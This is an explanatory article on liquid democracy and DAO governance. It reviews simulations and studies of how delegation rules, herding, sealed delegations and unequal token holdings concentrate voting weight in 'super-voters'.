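The greatest uncertainty is the value of the exponent γ. Gölz and colleagues suspect that real delegation networks resemble the case γ = 1, but they did not estimate any of the values in their simulations from delegation data. According to Li and Pournaras, nobody has yet estimated γ for any delegation network.

The paper collects measurements from other networks instead. The exponent γ is about 0.95 for citations between papers, 1.05 for the internet and 0.8 for collaborations between scientists or film actors. A study of 47 online social networks found values from roughly 0 to 1.5, with 30 per cent of the networks above 1. These figures suggest that γ = 2 is too high, but they do not rule out values somewhat above 1, where one person can gain far more voting weight than anyone else and letting voters name a second possible delegate may not help much.

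Delegating a vote also differs from citing a paper or following an account because it gives another person power over a decision. That might make people more careful about following the crowd, or more inclined to choose someone others have already vetted. Li and Pournaras note that standard methods could estimate γ from a list of timestamped delegations, which many blockchain organisations publish.

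## Friendship networks and popularity networks compared

The growth model lets newcomers delegate to any earlier member. Real voters would probably choose from a smaller circle, such as their friends or the people they follow online, which might limit how many votes one person can collect. In *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, Brill and colleagues simulated delegations along the links in real social networks, including parts of Facebook and Twitter. They mainly wanted to compare delegation rules, but their results also show how much the network matters.

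### Two ways of choosing a delegate

In most of the simulations, about a fifth of the members, chosen at random, vote. Everyone else ranks several possible delegates, as Google let its employees do in an internal experiment. The simulation fills each ranking one name at a time.

On Facebook, members choose only among their friends, and favour those with whom they share many other friends:

chance of picking j next ∝ (number of friends in common with j + 1)^α

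Suppose a member has three friends and shares no other friends with the first, three with the second and eight with the third. If the exponent α is 1, the three friends' chances of heading the member's list are 7, 29 and 64 per cent respectively. If α is 2, the chances are 1, 16 and 83 per cent.

In the popularity-based networks, members favour people with many incoming links:

chance of picking j next ∝ (incoming links to j + 1)^γ

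This has the same form as the rule in the growth model, and γ is again the popularity exponent. But on Twitter and the technology news site Slashdot, the links are connections users had already made on those sites rather than delegations. Members choose among the accounts they link to, and a person's following stays the same however many delegations they attract.

In the synthetic popularity networks, by contrast, everyone starts without links and may choose anybody. Each time a member lists someone as a possible delegate, that person becomes more likely to be listed again, so people become prominent through the system itself. A television personality who joined a party's platform would resemble the Twitter case, while a member known only for having many delegations would resemble the synthetic one.

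The number of friends a member shares with a possible delegate depends on the member, and one member's closest friend is a stranger to most of the others. A delegate's number of followers is the same for every member, so members who choose by follower count tend to choose the same few people.

### The largest shares

The table shows the largest weight share when about a fifth of members vote, averaged over repeated runs. Breadth-first and depth-first delegation are two of the six delegation rules that Brill and colleagues tried.

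| Network | Members | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Range over six rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (friendship) | 63,731 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Slashdot (popularity) | 79,120 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Twitter (popularity) | 456,626 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| Synthetic friendship | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Synthetic popularity | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

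Facebook and Slashdot are the fairest real networks to compare because they are similar in size. Under depth-first delegation, the largest share of voting weight is roughly nine times as high on Slashdot as on Facebook. It is three times higher again on Twitter, although Brill and colleagues found that adding members to their synthetic networks spreads the weight more evenly.

The two synthetic networks differ much less. Moving from friendship to popularity raises the largest share from 0.07 to 0.12 under depth-first delegation, and from 0.02 to 0.03 under breadth-first. Changing the delegation rule makes a bigger difference in both networks.

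Friendship networks concentrate votes much less than popularity networks do, but they still leave voters unequal. The Facebook network has about 12,746 casting voters, who cast five votes each on average. A voter with a share of 0.01 casts about 640 votes, or about 127 times the average. (Since 0.01 is a rounded figure, the true multiple could be anywhere from 64 to 191.) On Twitter, a share of 0.28 means about 128,000 votes, or more than 25,000 times the average.

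### Short paths or favourite delegates

*Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation* (Kotsialou and Riley, 2018) compares breadth-first and depth-first delegation using an example with five voters. In a version of that example, P ranks Q first and R second, while Q ranks T first and S second. R and S vote, and T abstains.

Depth-first delegation follows first choices for as long as it can. P's vote goes to Q and then to T, where it gets stuck, so it returns to Q and goes to Q's second choice, S. Q's own vote also ends with S, so S casts three votes and R casts one. Breadth-first delegation takes the shortest path to someone who votes directly. P's vote goes straight to R and Q's goes to S, so R and S cast two votes each.

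Kotsialou and Riley ask why S, who is only Q's second choice, should come before R, whom P named personally. A defender of depth-first delegation could answer that P trusts Q most and so might prefer Q's second choice to P's own. This argument is weaker when the delegation path is long, because P may know nothing about the people at the end of it.

In the simulations, each step of a depth-first path has about a one-in-five chance of landing on someone who votes, so a path should average about five steps. The simulated averages are 5.0 on Facebook, 4.9 on Slashdot and 6.1 on Twitter. Each extra step gives a path another chance to meet other paths, and paths that meet usually end at the same casting voter. Breadth-first paths average only 1.3 steps on Facebook and 1.2 on Twitter, because most people with dozens of contacts know at least one person who is voting. The votes stop at thousands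 of different people before they can merge.

Breadth-first delegation achieves this by often ignoring members' preferences. On Twitter, the average delegator's vote goes to someone between their third and fourth choice, and on Facebook a typical run sends at least one vote to somebody's 42nd choice. Brill and colleagues propose a compromise called MinSum, which picks the path with the lowest sum of ranks. On Twitter, switching from breadth-first delegation to MinSum raises the largest share only from 0.06 to 0.07, while the average rank of the chosen delegate improves from 3.4 to 1.4. Concentration rises much more under BordaBranching, a rule that minimises the total of the ranks over all delegators. It gives almost everyone on Twitter their first choice but raises the largest share to 0.29.

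Under depth-first delegation, a casting voter can also lose voting weight by receiving a vote, a defect Kotsialou and Riley consider serious. Suppose T, who had been abstaining, now delegates, ranking P first and R second. T's vote travels through P and Q to S. But P's and Q's votes can now pass through T, and both end with R. S gains T's vote but loses the other two, and so falls from three votes out of four to two out of five.

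Breadth-first delegation avoids this problem but can be manipulated in another way. A supporter who would have delegated to a popular candidate can instead vote directly and copy the candidate's ballot. People who know the supporter then have a shorter path to a casting voter, so votes that would have gone elsewhere may go to the supporter. The candidate and the supporter can gain votes in total even as the candidate's own weight falls. The largest share held by one person can therefore understate how many votes a bloc controls.

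Brill and colleagues prove that no rule can prevent this trick if it compares paths only by the ranks along them and makes each member pass on all votes to the same person. BordaBranching compares whole sets of delegations instead of single paths and resists both problems. However, it needs a fixed priority order among members to break ties, so it may treat two members in identical positions differently. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2023), in *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy*, avoid this conflict by letting a rule split a vote among several casting voters.

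LiquidFeedback's developers are more sceptical. Behrens (2015) argues in *Circular Delegations* that any system of ranked delegates must either sometimes override members' choices, treat delegators and direct voters unequally, or let extra support count against the side that receives it.

### How friendship keeps votes apart

When people choose close friends as delegates, their first choices are spread across many people. Two friends with many friends in common are likely to rank each other highly, and so are the people around them. Their votes tend to circulate within the group until they reach a member who votes, or are lost if nobody does. When people choose popular members, votes from distant parts of the network reach the same few people. If one of these people votes, the delegated votes stop there, and if not, they all pass to that person's delegate.

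Most of the difference in concentration between Facebook and Slashdot must come from where the counted votes end up. Lost votes cannot explain Facebook's low concentration, because with full rankings almost every vote there reaches a casting voter, compared with about 90 per cent on Slashdot.

Simulations by Brill and colleagues in *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* support this explanation. Members in the simulations want a representative with views close to their own, so they do not all need the same one. As the number of voters grows, the range of opinion within each group linked by delegations narrows.

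However, delegating only to contacts does not prevent votes from concentrating if everyone is looking for the same quality. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2018) simulated groups of 250 people who all want the same result but differ in how likely they are to judge correctly. Each person can delegate only to a neighbour in the network, but can see how accurate the neighbour's final representative is and may switch repeatedly. The simulations covered four kinds of network, including ones with a few highly connected hubs and ones made mostly of local ties. In every case, one person ended up voting for the whole group, because news of a better representative spread from neighbour to neighbour until nobody had a reason to choose anyone else.

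Friendship limits the concentration of voting weight mainly when people value closeness itself in a delegate. If members instead ask their friends who the best expert is, their votes may pass from friend to friend and still end up with one person.

### When friends' votes are lost

In the synthetic friendship networks, Brill and colleagues found that a high proportion of members were isolated when each could name only one delegate, especially if few people voted. They attribute this to close friends delegating to each other.

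A rough calculation shows how large the loss can be. Suppose everyone has five friends and names one at random, and a fifth of members vote. At each step, a vote has a 20 per cent chance of reaching someone who votes and a 16 per cent chance (four-fifths times one-fifth) of reaching a delegator who has named the previous person back, which traps it. Ignoring longer loops, about 44 per cent of the delegators' votes are lost. This happens even though the calculation ignores how close the friends are, because people with only a few contacts often choose each other by chance.

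In the synthetic popularity networks, far fewer members were isolated, except when very few people voted. A popular person receives many delegations but can delegate back to only one of those people, so most delegations lead away from small loops. A loop can still waste many votes if a popular member belongs to it.

Letting members name a second delegate almost eliminates the problem. If each member names only one, two friends who choose each other cannot pass their votes to anyone else. With two names each, a vote gets stuck only if everyone it can reach names nobody outside the group, and the number of people it can reach grows quickly with each step. Brill and colleagues found that the proportion of isolated members in the synthetic friendship networks fell to almost zero, even when few people voted. Three names were necessary when members favoured close friends very strongly (α = 10).

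Gölz and colleagues use the second delegate a voter names to direct votes away from people who already carry a lot of weight. Here the second delegate saves a vote that would otherwise be lost, but under depth-first delegation that vote can end up far beyond the voter's friends. In a typical run on the Facebook network, the longest delegation path had about 35 steps. A fallback ballot would save the vote without adding to anyone's weight.

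The LiquidFeedback developers point out that a loop breaks when any of its members votes. The simulations already account for this, because they ignore the delegations of everyone who votes. They count a person's vote as lost only when neither that person nor anyone along their chain of delegations voted.

Looking at a single decision can exaggerate how many votes are lost to delegation loops. In *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2021) expect members to notice when a delegate fails to vote and to choose someone else. They think software that rescues unused votes could weaken this learning. Members also vote on different issues, and a loop loses its votes only when none of its members votes. If two friends delegate to each other and each votes on a fifth of issues, independently of the other, their votes are lost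 on 64 per cent of issues. In a loop of five such friends, about the average size in the simulations of *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, the figure falls to 33 per cent.

Loops can also move concentrated weight from one person to another between issues. If five friends form a loop and the delegations of another 20 people lead into it, one friend may cast all 25 votes on one issue and a different friend may do so on the next. No one gains lasting control as long as different members vote on different issues. If the same friend is always the one who votes, the loop works like an ordinary delegation to that friend.

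### Trust networks and neighbours on a map

Brill and colleagues also ran simulations in which members rank delegates by trust ratings or distance instead of common friends or popularity. The trust ratings come from two Bitcoin exchanges, Bitcoin Alpha and Bitcoin OTC, whose users rate each other from −10 to +10. Members in these simulations rank the people they trust from the highest rating to the lowest. In a synthetic spatial network, 500 members have random positions on a plane and rank their nearest neighbours.

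In both cases, members choose whoever has the highest score with them, but the results differ. Across the six rules, the largest share ranges from 0.05 to 0.24 on the Bitcoin exchanges and from 0.06 to 0.12 in the spatial network. The difference is greater when the largest share is compared with the average. Only a tenth of members vote in the spatial network, so the average casting voter has a share of 0.02 and the heaviest has three to six times that. On the Bitcoin exchanges, the heaviest has about 38 to 235 times the average.

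On the exchanges, many users trust the same few people, even though each user is giving a personal opinion. In the spatial network, closeness is mutual, so people form small clusters. Members there had to name at least four people each to bring the proportion of isolated members close to zero. A network based on trust can therefore resemble either a popularity network or a friendship network, depending on whether people trust the same few members.

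A simple measure of link structure is the proportion of members who link to the best-connected person. The next table compares it with the largest share of voting weight held by any one person under depth-first delegation.

| Network | Members linked to the best-connected person | Largest share | Multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 11.3% | 0.28 | 25,600 |
| Bitcoin Alpha | 10.5% | 0.18 | 136 |
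| Bitcoin OTC | 9.1% | 0.18 | 212 |
| Slashdot | 3.2% | 0.09 | 1,420 |
| Facebook | 1.7% | 0.01 | 127 |

The networks rank in the same order on both measures, except that the Bitcoin exchanges tie on the largest share. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, but the Bitcoin exchanges rank where one would expect from their links, even though the formula for choosing delegates does not include popularity.

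In the Twitter network, no account has incoming links from more than 11.3 per cent of members, so direct delegations alone could give nobody a share larger than about that. The heaviest voter's share is 28 per cent, so other people must have passed on at least three-fifths of that voter's votes from earlier delegations.

The last column reflects the size of the network as well as its inequality. A casting voter's multiple cannot exceed the number of casting voters, which is about 750 on Bitcoin Alpha and 91,000 on Twitter. Facebook and Bitcoin Alpha have similar multiples, but the heaviest voter has about 1 per cent of the votes on Facebook and 18 per cent on Bitcoin Alpha. The multiple shows how much more weight a person has than other casting voters, but the share is a better guide to whether that person could swing a decision.

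### What a fairer test would need

The comparison between Facebook and the popularity networks changes both the network and the formula. Brill and colleagues used the friendship formula on Facebook and the popularity formula on Twitter and Slashdot, and did not report trying both on the same network. The Facebook results might have been much the same if members had favoured friends with many friends, because even the best-connected user was linked to fewer than 2 per cent of the others. Choosing by common friends also already favours popular people to some extent, because someone with a thousand friends will tend to have more friends in common with any given person than someone with ten.

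The synthetic networks avoid some of these difficulties because they have the same number of members, but they barely test the effect of friendship. Their friendship links are random, with an average of four per member. In a group of 1,000, two friends have on average about 998 × (4/999)², or 0.016, friends in common. More than 98 per cent of pairs of friends have none, so the formula usually picks one of a member's friends at random. This would explain why raising α made paths slightly longer but did not affect the weights. Real friends tend to know each other's friends, forming the tight circles that are supposed to keep votes local, and the synthetic networks leave these circles out.

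The Twitter result, though reported to two decimal places, is also uncertain, because it averages only three runs and may depend heavily on whether the few most-followed accounts happen to be among those that vote. The simulations give every member the same chance of voting, whereas delegates on the Pirate Party's platform were much more active than other members. If popular people nearly always voted, many votes would stop at the first popular person they reached instead of moving on to another. That could either divide the weight among several super-voters or secure the lead of whoever has the most followers.

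Finally, the weight figures are based on the assumption that members rank many people (in the real networks, all of their eligible contacts), but few voters would list 50 names. For the case closest to ordinary liquid democracy, where each member names only one delegate, Brill and colleagues reported how many votes are lost but not how concentrated the remaining votes are.

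## What changes when members can see who is popular

In the Twitter and Slashdot simulations, popularity was fixed in advance. If a platform shows delegations as they come in, members can also copy one another, which is known as herding. Li and Pournaras estimate its effect by simulating the same electorate with delegations visible and with delegations sealed until the count.

### A simulated electorate from Aarau

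The electorate comes from Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents voted on how to spend 50,000 francs on local projects (participatory budgeting). About 1,700 people cast valid ballots, and 222 of them also answered survey questions. Li and Pournaras scored these 222 for expertise, mainly on how well they said they understood local politics and how connected they were to the town. In the simulation, the top tenth (22 people) are the possible delegates, the next 40 per cent vote directly, and the bottom half (111 people) delegate their votes.

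Delegators favour people like themselves, and may also favour people whom others have chosen:

chance of picking j ∝ similarity to j × (delegations to j so far + 1)^γ

Similarity doubles if the two people live in the same district. It shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every 20 years between their ages and for every two points between them on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. When delegations are sealed, nobody knows how many each person has received, so Li and Pournaras set the popularity exponent γ to 0. When delegations are visible, γ is above 0, and the delegators choose one at a time in random order.

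Suppose Anna shares a delegator's district, age and politics, while Ben lives elsewhere, is 20 years older and two points away politically. If neither has any delegations, the delegator is about 15 times as likely to pick Anna as Ben. Ben becomes as likely a choice as Anna once he has five delegations if γ is 1.5, or about 14 if γ is 1.

### Where the votes went

With sealed delegations, the most popular delegate was the first choice of 14 per cent of delegators, or about 16 people. With visible delegations and γ at 1.5, the figure was 64 per cent, or about 71 people. The largest voting weight, including the delegate's own vote, rose from about 8 to 32 per cent of the electorate. The Gini coefficient among the delegates rose from 0.34 to 0.73.

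Over all voters, however, the Gini coefficient rose only from 0.44 to 0.48. Although described as covering all voters, this figure cannot include the delegators as people who cast no votes, because half the members at zero would put it at 0.5 or more. It does fit the 111 people who cast ballots. Of these, 89 cast one vote each, and the 22 delegates cast 133 between them, or about six each. The gap between these two groups alone produces a Gini coefficient of 0.40, and herding cannot change it, because the same half of the electorate always delegates to the same 22 people. Herding only moves votes between delegates, whose differences add roughly 0.04 to the coefficient under sealing and 0.08 when γ is 1.5. The overall coefficient therefore rises only slightly even though the leading delegate gains more than four times as many delegations.

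### When delegates can delegate too

The Aarau simulation also limits concentration because delegates never pass votes on. Even someone chosen by every delegator would cast only 112 of the 222 votes. Li and Pournaras remove this limit in a separate model, where 150 voters arrive one after another and may delegate to someone who has also delegated.

When members could see how many votes each delegate held, one delegate ended up with almost all of them, and the effective number of delegates fell to about 1. With sealed delegations, the effective number was about 10, and the top delegate held about 24% of the votes.

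That sealed share is still about 36 of 150 votes, so hiding the counts does not get rid of super-voters. As in the growth model, a large tree can keep attracting votes even when nobody knows who is popular. Li and Pournaras compare the collapse under visible counts to that in networks where γ is well above 1. The collapse is therefore best read as an example of very strong herding, and an ordinary platform might see much less herding.

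### The order in which people choose

In the growth model, members gained weight by joining early. In the Aarau simulation, all 22 delegates are available from the start, but the order in which the delegators choose still matters. If two delegates are equally similar to everyone, the first delegator picks one of them by chance. When γ is 1.5, the second delegator makes the same choice with probability 0.74, and if that happens, the third does so with probability 0.84. If somebody else had gone first, the other delegate might have taken the lead.

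Li and Pournaras ran the election 40 times with the delegators in different random orders and measured how much the winning sets of projects differed between runs. The difference was 0.11 under sealing, where results vary only because of which delegates people happen to pick, and 0.32 with visible delegations and γ at 3. In the visible case, the leading delegate held 94 per cent of the delegations. The leading delegate had supported 78 per cent of the winning projects that would have lost under full turnout, compared with 22 per cent under sealing. So one person's tastes shaped much of the budget, and which delegate came to lead depended partly on luck.

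A γ of 3 is an extreme case, twice the highest value that Li and Pournaras consider plausible. Changing the rule for counting votes affected stability more than hiding the delegations did. The figures above come from the rule Aarau used, which is designed to give every group of voters a fair share of the budget. Under a simpler rule that funds the projects with the most points until the money runs out, the results differed by 0.40 from run to run even with sealed delegations.

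### When popular delegates fail to vote

Li and Pournaras tested how much damage absent delegates could do by removing the six with the most delegations, just under 30 per cent of the 22, and counting the lost ballots.

| What each delegator provides | Sealed | Visible, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 30.2% | 50.6% |
| Up to three delegates, in order of preference | 20.7% | 41.5% |
| Ranked delegates and a fallback ballot | about 3% | about 3% |

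The largest possible loss is 52.7 per cent, which is all the delegated votes plus the six delegates' own. So at γ = 1.5, nearly every delegator who named one person named one of these six. Five other participatory budgeting elections gave a similar result, with losses rising from 26.2 to 48.9 per cent.

Concentration raises the average loss if popular delegates are more likely to fail than others. If delegates failed at random, each delegator would have the same six-in-22 chance of having picked one who failed, and about 16 per cent of ballots would be lost whatever the value of γ. Delegates in blockchain organisations often miss votes, and an attacker would have good reason to target those with the most voting weight. Li and Pournaras point to the threats and pressure that members of the US Electoral College faced in 2016. Accidental failures may be less of a worry, at least if popular delegates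 are as active as they were in the Pirate Party.

Naming backup delegates helps less when herding is strong, because the backups are often popular too and fail at the same time. A fallback ballot works no matter how concentrated the delegations are, because it returns the vote to its owner. The only votes still lost, about 3 per cent, are the failed delegates' own ballots, and the same calculation gives 3 per cent in all twenty other elections that Li and Pournaras checked.

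These figures assume that every delegator fills in a fallback ballot. If only half did, about 12 per cent of ballots would be lost under sealing. Many people delegate because they do not want to work out how to vote, so those who depend most on their delegates may be the least likely to fill in a fallback ballot. Fallback ballots also do not reduce concentration when the leading delegate votes.

### How strongly do people follow the crowd?

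The simulation cannot show that visible counts cause herding, because Li and Pournaras build herding into the visible condition and leave it out of the sealed one. They chose the values of γ themselves, and the people of Aarau never delegated to anyone. Li and Pournaras note that existing experiments on liquid democracy have not varied whether voters can see each other's delegations. The evidence that people follow visible popularity comes from other settings.

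*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the best-known experiment, run on a news site where users rate each other's comments. The researchers altered comment ratings at random over five months, in a study of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Random assignment matters because highly rated comments may simply be better, as Taylor (2013) points out in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. An artificial boost made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to rate a comment positively and raised its final rating by 25 per cent on average. Artificial negative ratings had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. Herding appeared in discussions of politics and business but not in those of economics or IT.

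A similar experiment on Reddit found a smaller effect. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) report that a random up-vote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent, while a down-vote lowered it by 5 per cent. Reddit ranks posts partly by score, so an up-vote can also put a post in front of more people. The site in the earlier experiment ranked by time alone, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). A delegation platform that listed its most popular delegates first would give them more exposure as well as the advantage of visible popularity.

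Rating a comment is very different from choosing a delegate, because it gives nobody power and a user can approve of any number of comments, whereas a vote can go to only one delegate at a time. Petitions are closer to politics, but the evidence from them is mixed. For *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) posted 400 similar petitions on Change.org and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures. Petitions that started with 5 signatures attracted an average of 0.47 more from people who signed only one of the petitions, compared with 0.81 for those that started with 59. It took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more. In the formula for choosing delegates, this effect corresponds very roughly to a γ of 0.24. When the researchers included people who signed several of the petitions, the difference was small enough to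 be due to chance.

The way a site displays popularity may matter more than the counts themselves. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) studied the British government's petition site, which had always shown signature counts but in March 2012 began listing the six fastest-growing petitions on its homepage. The total number of signatures did not rise, but signatures became more concentrated, with the Gini coefficient across petitions rising from 0.85 to 0.92. The study compared signatures before and after the change, without random assignment, and fewer people were starting petitions by then, so other changes may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a list of leading delegates could concentrate votes even on a platform where members can already look up the counts.

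The experiment most like choosing a delegate found a much higher exponent. For *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) put 800 people into groups of ten and asked them to judge whether a picture contained more blue or yellow dots. Participants then saw how often each member of their group had been copied and how accurate each had recently been, and had to choose one to copy. The estimated exponent for popularity was 2.76, well above the range that Li and Pournaras consider plausible, but it applies only to the part of the choice based on popularity. Popularity had over three times as much influence as accuracy when participants saw accuracy for one previous round, but less than half as much when they saw it for ten.

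People also seem to consider whether popularity is informative. In a quiz experiment with 269 participants, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, found that when scores were hidden, people relied on how often others had been copied if that earlier copying had been based on scores. When they could see the scores, they preferred to use those. Herding might therefore be weaker on platforms where delegates have a public record. However, quiz questions have right answers, so a quiz score is a clearer sign of ability than a voting record is of a good delegate.

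Measurements from existing networks point to exponents below 1.5 for social ties. Li and Pournaras take their upper limit from *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (Kunegis, Blattner and Moser, 2013), which covers 47 networks, including film ratings and Wikipedia edits as well as links between people. All five networks classed as social in that paper, among them Facebook friendships, had exponents below 1. The values above 1 came from Wikipedia-style editing and from records of interactions, such as messages on Twitter or songs played.

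Together, these studies make it likely that visible counts would concentrate delegations, but they do not show by how much. Estimating γ from real delegation records would not isolate this effect, because popular delegates may keep gaining votes for being good at the job. A direct test would show the counts to some randomly chosen groups of members and hide them from others.

### Sealing delegations until the count

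In the system that Li and Pournaras propose, members submit encrypted ballots and lists of delegates. The decryption keys are split among a committee, and nobody can read a submission until enough committee members release their parts after voting closes. Everything then becomes public so that anyone can check the count. Delegates therefore vote without knowing whom they represent, or how many people. In the Aarau simulation, when delegates followed their own preferences, the result agreed with full turnout on 82.5 per cent of comparisons between two projects, slightly less than the 84.7 per cent reached when the bottom half abstained. Agreement rose to 90.8 per cent when delegates cast the average of their delegators' preferences, but delegates cannot learn those preferences in the encrypted system.

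Delegates who don't know their own voting weight could also be less careful, since they would feel less of the social pressure that may have influenced delegates with a lot of weight in the Pirate Party.

Sealing delegations cannot hide popularity that comes from outside the platform. A television personality would still be famous, and delegates could still campaign and boast of their support, although they could not prove it before the count. The simulation leaves out these influences because it sets γ to 0, which means members choose delegates only by similarity. It therefore probably understates how concentrated sealed delegations would be.

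The protection also ends with each vote, because once the delegations are public, members can see who was popular and delegate to the same people in the next round. *Kite* (2025), a design for blockchain organisations, avoids this by keeping each delegation secret, even from the delegate who receives it. It also prevents members from passing on votes delegated to them, so long delegation paths can't form.

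## Delegation in blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) manages software, and often a shared treasury, through voting rules written into programs on a blockchain. Members hold tokens, which they can usually buy and sell, and each token normally carries one vote. Uniswap, for instance, runs an exchange for crypto-assets, and its token holders vote on technical changes and grants. Holders who do not want to follow every proposal can delegate their votes to another account. Delegations are public, so researchers can count them.

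*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 large DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain. Most blockchain organisations allow only one step of delegation, so if A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A's votes stay with B. This is closer to Miller's proxy voting than to full liquid democracy. Super-voters in these organisations must therefore get their votes from their own tokens or from people who delegated to them directly.

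*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) analyses over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals in 18 DAOs. On average, holders delegated only 17 per cent of voting tokens, and these were concentrated on the most popular delegates. Even a delegate who received all of them would control just 17 per cent of the tokens, plus their own.

A newer measurement looks far more lopsided. In October 2026, according to *Systematizing DAO Governance*, the largest delegate in the median DAO held 42 per cent of delegated voting power, the top five held 89 per cent and the top ten 98 per cent. These percentages have a different denominator, which excludes tokens that nobody has delegated and, in many DAOs, includes tokens that holders have delegated to themselves. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, lists Compound, ENS and Uniswap among the DAOs where holders must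 delegate before they can vote, even if only to their own account. A delegate with 42 per cent may therefore have been chosen by many holders or may simply own many tokens.

### Three ways to double a share

If ten members hold nine tokens each and all cast their own votes, each has 9 of the 90 votes, or 10 per cent. The table shows three changes that would each double member A's share, and then all three together.

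| What changes | Votes A casts | Votes cast in total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 90 | 10% |
| A owns 18 tokens and the others own 8 each | 18 | 90 | 20% |
| One member delegates to A | 18 | 90 | 20% |
| Only A and four others vote | 9 | 45 | 20% |
| All three | 26 | 58 | 45% |

In the combined case, A has 18 tokens of their own and 8 from a delegator, and four of the other eight members vote. A casts 45 per cent of the votes but controls only 29 per cent of the tokens. Someone who saw only the 45 per cent could not tell how much of it came from A's own holdings, delegation or low turnout. The right remedy depends on the cause, because asking delegators to name a second delegate would do nothing about unequal holdings or low turnout.

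### Unequal holdings

Much of the concentration in real DAOs comes from unequal token ownership, and delegation usually adds to it. In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. Pahari and colleagues also compared the combined share of the top ten delegates with that of the top ten direct voters. The delegates' share was more than 5 percentage points higher in about a fifth of the DAOs. The gap was largest in Gitcoin, at 19.5 points, and negligible in about 40 per cent of the DAOs with delegation.

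Holdings are hard to trace to people. In the European Central Bank working paper *Who to regulate?*, Born, Gati and colleagues found that the top 100 holders had over 80 per cent of the tokens in each of four DAOs. Many of those tokens belonged to the projects themselves or were held by exchanges, possibly on behalf of thousands of customers.

Delegation can also make one large owner look like several independent voters. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, studied Uniswap accounts that ranked among the top five voters at least once between September 2020 and April 2022. Accounts affiliated with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm and early investor, received roughly 3,000 times as many delegated votes as comparable accounts, presumably because many top voters relied almost entirely on their own tokens. In eleven votes in which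 the firm took part, its affiliates voted against it only once. A measure that treats each affiliate as a separate person would understate the firm's influence.

One precaution is to check where each delegate's votes come from. According to Bongaerts and colleagues, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) distinguishes delegates with wider support from those who get at least half of their votes from a single holder.

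Some holders give up their votes without choosing a representative. Curve, another exchange, gives the most votes and the largest share of profits to members who lock up their tokens for four years. Convex, a separate company, locks tokens on members' behalf and gives them a tradable substitute that still earns income, but it keeps the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex controlled 53 per cent of Curve's voting power. Another such company, Aura, controlled 65 per cent of the votes in Balancer.

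### Votes that nobody casts

Low turnout alone can concentrate voting weight, as MakerDAO shows. Before October 2021, according to a presentation of *Is there wisdom among the DAO Crowd*, an average of only 4.5 per cent of its tokens were used to vote, and the top voter cast an average of 48 per cent of the votes. If both averages describe the same ballots, the top voter needed only about 2 per cent of all tokens to do this.

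In a summary of his study with Miyazaki, Hall writes that even the most powerful delegates tend to hold a small fraction of circulating tokens, and that their outsized share of the votes cast largely reflects how many tokens go unused. Hall advises a16z's crypto research team, and a16z was Uniswap's top voter in both of the ECB paper's snapshots, according to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*. The arithmetic is still sound, but it is limited comfort to members who are outvoted, since unused tokens can stop a super-voter only if their owners vote.

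*Systematizing DAO Governance* reports that turnout in the median DAO is about 4.3 per cent of the token supply. Many DAOs set a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a valid result, partly to prevent a few people from deciding alone. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the calculation was possible, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. That delegate might still lose the vote, but meeting the quorum would not guarantee that anyone else had taken part. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass unless more holders delegated.

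Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, gives sensible reasons not to vote. Small holders gain little from studying a proposal and have almost no chance of deciding it, and investors who spread their money over many projects cannot follow them all. Other holders would find it difficult to vote even if they wanted to. Across the 36 DAOs that require registration, Pahari and colleagues found that on average only 21 per cent of eligible tokens were registered. In 14 of these DAOs, more tokens were held in exchanges and lending services than were registered to vote, and those services rarely let customers vote with them.

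Letting exchanges vote would raise turnout but could create new super-voters. The exchange Binance registered to vote in Uniswap in 2022 but withdrew after a public outcry, calling the registration a mistake. Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges pass the votes back to customers in proportion to their holdings.

Low participation is not inevitable. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports steady or rising engagement in DAOs on a different blockchain, the Internet Computer, where voting is cheaper and decisions are faster.

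Delegation should help too, because it puts idle tokens to use. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) proves that delegation tends to spread power if all absent holders are counted as a single bloc. Suppose five of the ten equal members, who hold 9 tokens each, stay away and so form a bloc of 45 tokens. If they delegate to five different voters, the largest bloc falls to 18. If they all choose A, it rises to 54. The result therefore depends on no delegate becoming too large. Counting absent holders as a bloc is also debatable, because they cannot pass anything together. If only votes cast are counted, A's share is 20 per cent both before the five delegate and after they spread their votes evenly.

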